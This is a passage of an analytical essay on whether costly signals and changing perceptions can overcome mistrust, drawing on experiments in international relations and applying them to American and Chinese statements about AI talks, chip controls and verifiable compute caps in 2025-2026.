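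The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued in 2005 that peaceful states can always escape mistrust by first cooperating on something of moderate importance. Both kinds of state lose equally if the other side takes advantage of them, but only a hostile state gains by taking advantage, so it gives up more by cooperating. The first step must be important enough that a hostile state will not forgo the gain, but not so important that a peaceful state will not take the risk. In Kydd's model, such a step exists no matter how little the two sides trust each other at first.

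Yoder and Haynes turned the model into a game played for money. They recruited 321 people at Purdue University, almost all undergraduates, and collected 8,046 observations over 18 sessions. In each game the experimenters paired players at random and made each one either peaceful or hostile by changing the payoffs.

| Outcome in the second round | Peaceful player gets | Hostile player gets |
|---|---|---|
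| Both cooperate | $1.00 | $0.67 |
| Player defects, partner cooperates | $0.67 | $1.00 |
| Both defect | $0.33 | $0.33 |
| Player cooperates, partner defects | $0 | $0 |

Each player knew their own type and the chance that their partner was peaceful (one third, one half or two thirds), but not the partner's actual type. The first round had the same payoffs multiplied by a figure between 0.2 and 2, so the stakes of cooperating as a signal could be low or high. Before the second round, each player saw the partner's move, guessed the partner's type for a 50-cent prize and stated how sure they were.

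Costly signals worked roughly as the theory predicts. At the lowest stakes, fewer than 60 per cent of the players who cooperated in the first round were peaceful, compared with nearly 85 per cent at the highest stakes. If the two types were about equally common overall, the likelihood ratios were roughly 0.7 and 0.2. Players' trust also rose more after a partner had cooperated at high stakes than at low stakes.

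Players still cooperated much less than the model predicted. It predicted that two peaceful players would always cooperate in the second round in 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes. The highest cooperation rate in any of them was 54 per cent, with high initial trust. With low trust, peaceful pairs failed to cooperate between 60 and 80 per cent of the time even at moderate stakes, which counts against Kydd's claim that initial distrust need not matter.

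Part of the shortfall was error. When peaceful players would have done better by cooperating first, given how others were actually playing, 43 per cent of them defected. Yoder and Haynes compared these defectors' beliefs with those of the cooperators after both had seen a partner cooperate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the defectors' trust rose by 0.189 on average and the cooperators' by 0.254. The defectors guessed the partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for the cooperators. The experimenters had told everyone the starting odds, so different prior information cannot easily explain the gap. This makes the gap the clearest evidence of bias in the four lines of research on these questions.

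The bias was mild, though. The defectors' trust rose by about three quarters as much as the cooperators', whereas the trust of an observer with a fixed image of an enemy would not have risen at all. The players also faced anonymous students with whom they had no history. Yoder and Haynes accept that policymakers may reason better than undergraduates and so behave more as the model predicts. But a real government, unlike the players, never learns the odds in advance, and it has far more than a dollar at stake.

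### Seeing the other side's point of view

The security dilemma can also make a hostile act weaker evidence of hostility. In the table, a hostile state commits such an act with probability 0.8 and a peaceful one with probability 0.4. If the act is a military build-up and the peaceful state is frightened, its probability might be 0.7. The build-up then raises belief in hostility from 90 per cent to 91 instead of 95. Observers tend to miss this because they know they mean no harm themselves. Jervis quotes the historian Herbert Butterfield, who wrote that the other party "cannot see the inside of your mind".

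Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, tested one possible remedy, asking people to imagine the opponent's point of view, in matching survey experiments on the Chinese and American publics. They found signs of security-dilemma thinking in both countries, more strongly among the Chinese respondents. Taking the other side's perspective changed people's policy preferences, often in favour of escalation. Landau-Wells (2024), in *Effort versus accuracy*, summarises the result as showing that perspective taking could lead to escalation or restraint, depending on what a person already believed about the adversary.

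The result seems to depend heavily on what people already believe. Someone who thinks the other government wants to dominate will imagine a government planning to dominate when he takes its point of view. This is consistent with his belief but adds no evidence for it. If the exercise leaves him more convinced of the other side's hostility, he has treated his own suspicion as new evidence. But a preference for escalation does not prove bias, because he may have realised that the other side is frightened and reasonably decided that frightened states are dangerous.

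People may also be bad at taking another person's perspective. Landau-Wells gave 839 people in the United States questions about climate change or illegal immigration. Half rated the dangers they themselves saw in the issue, on nine kinds of harm, and the other half guessed how people worried about it would answer. Among the guessers, only those who also thought the issue dangerous did better than chance. Thinking first about the worried people's emotions did not significantly help. These respondents were not trying to understand an enemy and had no reason to suspect deception, so the task would presumably be harder for a defence minister.

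People who train officials still give this advice. In a monograph for American policymakers on how people in China and the United States perceive each other, Abbe (2026) discusses perspective taking as a proposed way to correct misperception and warns of its risks.

### Groups, advisers and leaders

Few leaders judge an opponent alone; Dulles, for example, argued his case before the National Security Council. But colleagues may not correct a leader's error. For *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Carly Wayne, Kertzer and colleagues ran a large experiment in which individuals and small groups assessed an adversary's resolve and then received new information, including costly signals. The groups began with significantly higher estimates of resolve than the individuals did and revised them less.

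Starting points might explain some of that, since a group that is already nearly certain has less reason to change its view. If the members had all read the same information, the higher starting point itself would be harder to justify, because agreement among people with one source adds little evidence. The experiment shows that discussion can make first impressions harder to change, but because it measured resolve, it doesn't show that groups are slower to recognise peaceful intentions.

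Earlier experiments bear more directly on friendly acts. In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making*, Kertzer and colleagues (2022) used three large group experiments to study several biases, including reactive devaluation, which means thinking less of a proposal because an opponent made it. Groups were as prone to the biases as individuals, whether or not they had a leader, and diverse groups did about as well as uniform ones. Reactive devaluation would have been familiar to Osgood, and Jervis's objection to his example applies here too. The source of a proposal can be a fair reason to doubt it, so researchers have to rule that out before they can call the reaction a bias.

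As another safeguard, Jervis proposed in the 1968 article that governments employ people to argue for unpopular readings of the evidence. He pointed out that in 1962 only someone trying to prove that the Soviet Union would take great risks was likely to notice that ships with unusually large hatches were riding high in the water on their way to Cuba, as they would with missiles aboard. The finding on diversity is discouraging for this proposal, but the experiments leave it largely untested because a mixed group differs from one with an appointed dissenter.

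A general worry about this research is that findings from ordinary people may not apply to leaders. Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, compared 162 pairs of experimental treatments given to both political elites and the public, and concluded that political scientists overstate how much the two groups differ. This makes it risky to dismiss the survey results just because the respondents were not ministers. But the comparison covers many kinds of political decision, and leaders who respond like the public to a short scenario may respond differently to an opponent they have dealt with for years.

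Records of real deliberations avoid that difficulty, though they cannot isolate causes as an experiment can. In *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, Tyler Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024) assembled 2,685 discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, which includes all of Dulles's time in office. They estimated how hawkish each of 1,134 officials was. The more hawks dominated a discussion, the more likely the president was to choose a conflictual policy, even after accounting for the president's own disposition.

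## How far the model fits American and Chinese views of the AI race

Records of what American and Chinese leaders tell their advisers about each other's AI programmes are not yet public. The evidence is therefore what officials and commentators say in public, which is open to the same doubt as Dulles's speeches.

The United States and China have both made moves on AI since 2025 that could be conciliatory. In Holsti's terms, the other side can attribute such a move to changed intentions, to weakness (which in a technology race usually means being behind) or to trickery. Sorting remarks by these explanations is only an analogy with his study, which followed one man for six years. A few remarks by different people show which explanations people use, but not whether any one person's view of the rival's character stays the same while his view of its conduct improves. A proper test would mask "China"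 in several years of an American official's speeches on AI and score them on Holsti's four scales, then do the same with a Chinese official's speeches, masking "the United States".

### The return of official talks

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Official talks on AI safety lapsed for two years, as Thorbecke (2026) recounts in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*. Donald Trump and Xi agreed to restart them at a summit in Beijing in May 2026.

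The first session took place in September, during a round of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. They are worded almost identically, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it.

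Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not launch major military actions by itself.

Joint promises like these are a poor test of the bad faith model, and one-sided moves are a better one. When both sides give the same thing at the same time, neither has to explain why the other conceded.

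### American moves, as people in China explain them

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published a letter urging the United States and China to agree on a "speed limit" for AI development. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also called for a coordinated slowdown. Neither spoke for the US government, and Trump rejected the idea.

Forlini (2026) collected the Chinese reactions in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called the American discussion "fear-mongering" that would hamper global governance of AI. Others in China saw the calls as another attempt, like the limits on chip exports, to protect the American lead. Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, called Amodei's letter self-serving and noted that it came just as the gap between Chinese and American models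 was shrinking.

Babic's explanation combines weakness (the Americans are losing their lead) with trickery (they present a commercial interest as a concern for safety). Dulles explained the Soviet troop cuts in the same two ways.

The suspicion has some basis. Amodei also thinks the United States should not sell China advanced chips. An equal speed limit would roughly preserve the present gap, and a chip ban might widen it, so an American who cared only about staying ahead could well have written the same letter. But Trump, who wrote that week "Whoever wins AI, wins!", wanted no limit at all. Wanting to win doesn't reliably lead Americans to propose slowing down, so the proposal is at least weak evidence that the people who made it are worried.

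The official talks met with similar distrust. Thorbecke reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that safety talks could become another way to contain China's technological rise. Some Americans have made that suspicion easier to hold. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former US officials argued the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. The former officials may have been trying to reassure sceptics at home, but people in Beijing can read their remarks too.

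Chinese suspicion has stronger grounds in the case of American chip sales. In July 2025, after the Trump administration let Nvidia resume sales of one of its weaker AI chips to China, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. A Chinese official who then saw the sales as a trap could cite Lutnick's own statement as evidence.

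Other Chinese statements were much warmer. Xie Feng, the ambassador to Washington, said after Xi's visit that the dialogue proved AI could be a new frontier for cooperation, and called for joint "guardrails and brakes", according to *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026). The commentator Zhang Yue wrote in November, in Yicai Global's *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation*, that the two countries had made more progress than expected. Neither man attributed American cooperation to weakness or deceit. But Xie was speaking to an American magazine, while Yuyuan Tantian writes mainly for readers in China, so the difference in tone may partly reflect the audience.

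### Chinese moves, as Americans explain them

In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at a conference in Shanghai. Three days earlier the Trump administration had published an AI Action Plan that called for countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. American officials therefore had an unfriendly explanation for Li's proposal before he made it, which was that China was seeking influence. That explanation may still have been correct, since a country that founds an organisation usually gains influence through it.

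The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control when he visited the White House in September 2026, while Trump resisted curbs. Paul Triolo, an American analyst whom Forlini interviewed before the visit, thought Xi sincerely wanted a serious dialogue on the safety of the most advanced models. He thought the main obstacle was the lack of basic agreement on matters such as which models to test.

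Bessent's position is harder to classify. Before the Shenzhen meeting, he said that the dialogue would guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding, but that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the countries, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards, he counted the military agreement among the trip's major achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

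Bessent also said the Chinese were "probably many years behind" in chipmaking. That sounds like Holsti's weakness explanation, but Bessent wasn't explaining why China had agreed to anything.

Bessent's remarks about shared risks imply a reason for agreement that is missing from Holsti's categories. China may agree because it fears the same accidents, without having become friendlier, being weak or lying. An official who sees a rival this way can cooperate without explaining its conduct away. But he has little reason to think better of the rival when it keeps the agreement, because he thinks it is only protecting itself. His image of the rival could stay as fixed as Dulles's, even if he never dismisses an offer.

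### Public opinion and culture

Surveys can show whether a general image changes, because many people answer the same question. In *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues reported telephone interviews with 1,002 adults in mainland China between April and June 2025. Seventeen per cent called the United States a friend of China, and 83 per cent said it was not.

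The two governments announced a truce in their tariff war on 12 May, partway through the interviews. The share of respondents who called the United States a friend rose from 13 per cent before the truce to 20 per cent after it, and the share who wanted China to pursue mainly friendly cooperation rose from 18 per cent to 28. Different people were interviewed before and after the truce, and the first rise is not much larger than chance could produce in samples of this size. Still, both changes are evidence against the bad faith model, because a conciliatory act seems to have improved respondents' overall judgement of the United States and not just their view of its trade policy.

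The same survey partly supports the idea that friendliness is linked to weakness. Of the respondents who thought the American economy was stronger than China's, 32 per cent favoured friendly cooperation, compared with 23 per cent of the whole sample. Those who thought China's was stronger were more supportive than average of limiting American power. If Chinese officials think the same way, Americans have some reason to expect China to become less accommodating as it grows stronger.

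American opinion of China has shifted too. Abbe cites Pew Research Center surveys in which the share of Americans with a favourable view rose from 14 per cent in 2023 to 27 per cent in 2026, although 71 per cent still had an unfavourable one. These surveys measure general opinion of China, and people may react differently to its moves on AI.

Abbe starts from the idea of the "mirror image", which dates from the same period as Holsti's study. The psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner wrote in 1961, after visiting the Soviet Union, that the Russians' distorted picture of Americans was a "mirror image" of the Americans' picture of them. Abbe sees the same pattern today in the United States and China, which each describe the other as expansionist and escalatory. Two countries can hold matching pictures of each other and both revise them, so a mirror image is not the same as inherent bad faith. Abbe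 comes closer to Holsti when she discusses Nancy Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan, after which American leaders remarked that each side read too much into the other's actions and too little into its restraint.

She also asks whether the two cultures explain behaviour differently. In the experiments she reviews, Americans tend to explain what people do by their lasting character, while East Asians give more weight to circumstances. That habit could make Chinese observers less prone to a fixed image of an enemy, but only if they also apply it to hostile acts. Dulles put Soviet concessions down to circumstances but Soviet hostility down to character, and that combination protected his image of the Soviet Union.

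One of her examples concerns the psychology behind Holsti's account. In American experiments on cognitive dissonance, people who argue against their own beliefs for a small reward change those beliefs more than people who get a large one, presumably because a small reward doesn't justify what they said. In 1965 researchers tried this in Hong Kong, giving refugees from mainland China either a lantern or a radio worth ten times as much to record a speech predicting smaller rice rations. The size of the reward made no difference. If dissonance works differently in China, Holsti's explanation of Dulles may not apply to Chinese leaders.

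The pattern may still apply to Chinese views of the United States. Abbe notes that Chinese respondents in the perspective-taking experiment by Kertzer and colleagues interpreted American de-escalation as weakness and became more inclined to escalate. She also cites a recent comparison of Americans and Chinese on twelve cognitive tasks that found very few differences, which is a good reason not to rely heavily on cultural explanations.

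### The case for suspicion

Americans can doubt Chinese promises on AI without having a closed image of China. So far, China has given up very little to make them. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither side had explained how that agreement would work. A government could have made both promises just as easily without intending to keep them.

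China's record adds to the doubt. In 2015 Xi agreed with President Barack Obama that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets, and said that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. American officials later accused China of going back on both. American prosecutors have also charged people with smuggling restricted Nvidia chips to China, and *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) notes accusations of AI theft. The alleged hacking matters most here because it would break Xi's own promise about technology, whereas smuggling breaks American export rules, which China never accepted.

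Miles Yu of the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington, makes a broader argument. Yu, in *China Not a Competitor, but America's Top Adversary*, does not discuss AI, but his conclusion would apply to it. He argues that competitors accept common rules and each other's right to succeed, whereas China blocks foreign websites, subsidises its industries and treats free societies as a threat. He also points to 265,919 Chinese students in the United States, against about 800 Americans studying in China. (That is about 330 to one, not the "more than 3,000" he gives.)

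Yu's argument depends on the claim that a government that cannot tolerate free speech at home will not keep to the rules abroad. This is too strong as a general law. The Soviet government did not tolerate free speech either, yet it signed the Austrian treaty and withdrew its troops. Repression at home may well make bad faith abroad more likely. But whether or not Yu is right about China, someone who infers its intentions entirely from its political system disregards evidence about how it behaves in negotiations, and that is nearly a pure case of the bad faith model.

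Chinese officials can make a comparable case. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions again, this time including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Officials in Beijing could reasonably conclude from that that Washington put its lead ahead of safety.

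### Whether there is a race at all

Some researchers think the idea of a race causes much of the harm. Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University has argued that people overstate the race between the United States and China. In 2018 he and Stephen Cave warned that talk of an AI race could be harmful even if nobody was racing, because it tempts developers to cut corners on safety and can set off the competition it describes. If one country speeds up out of fear, the other can cite this as proof that its own fear was justified.

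Thorbecke observes that American technology companies cite China as the reason they cannot slow down, although their recent behaviour suggests that they put the fiercest pressure on one another. Abbe cites work by David Kang and colleagues disputing the common view in Washington that China seeks global dominance.

By the autumn of 2026, however, it was hard to call the race a fiction. Trump described AI as something a country wins. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Forlini that Xi sees AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to reshape the technological balance of power. The companies may have exaggerated the race at first, but leaders who believe in it now have reason to compete.

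Much depends on what the winner gets. If the leading country could use advanced AI to disarm or dominate the other, even a peaceful rival has to worry about coming second, and an observer can infer little about its intentions from its haste. If the prize is mostly commercial, the two countries can compete hard without threatening each other. This is roughly what Xie meant by a race of catching up with one another and not a wrestling match. The governments don't have to settle this question before they talk. Gewirtz and Sheehan wrote in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (2026) that the two countries weren't ready to slow down but still had plenty to discuss.

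### Moves that would be hard to fake

To send a costly signal on AI, a hostile government would have to give up something it badly wants to keep, such as secrecy, computing power or a lead.

| Move | What a hostile government would lose | How the other side could check |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge to keep humans in military decisions | Almost nothing | Hardly at all |
| Prompt warning about an accident with its own model | Secrecy about a weakness | Compare warnings with incidents it detects itself |
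| Letting the other side's experts test a model before release | Secrecy about what the model can do | The tests themselves |
| Cap on computing power for training | A chance to pull ahead or catch up | Inspect data centres, track chips and electricity |
| Looser American chip controls | Part of the American lead | Sales and licence records |

The governments have so far taken steps near the top of the table. Bessent expected them to exchange best practices for testing models, a much smaller step than letting the other side run the tests. The incident channel could become more informative with use. Setting it up required little of the governments, but one that promptly reported its own embarrassing failure would be telling a rival something it would rather hide.

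Verification would make the larger moves more informative, because a government that planned to cheat would be less willing to accept inspection. But verification is difficult for AI, because computers that train a medical model look much like computers that train a military one, and inspectors who get close enough to tell the difference may learn secrets. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed having chips log evidence of what they train, so that inspectors could check for large training runs without seeing the model's contents.

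Inspectors can establish that a government has kept to a cap, but not why it accepted one. A suspicious American could still attribute China's acceptance of a fully verified cap to a shortage of chips. That explanation would be much harder to defend if China accepted the cap when it had plenty of chips and was gaining on the United States.
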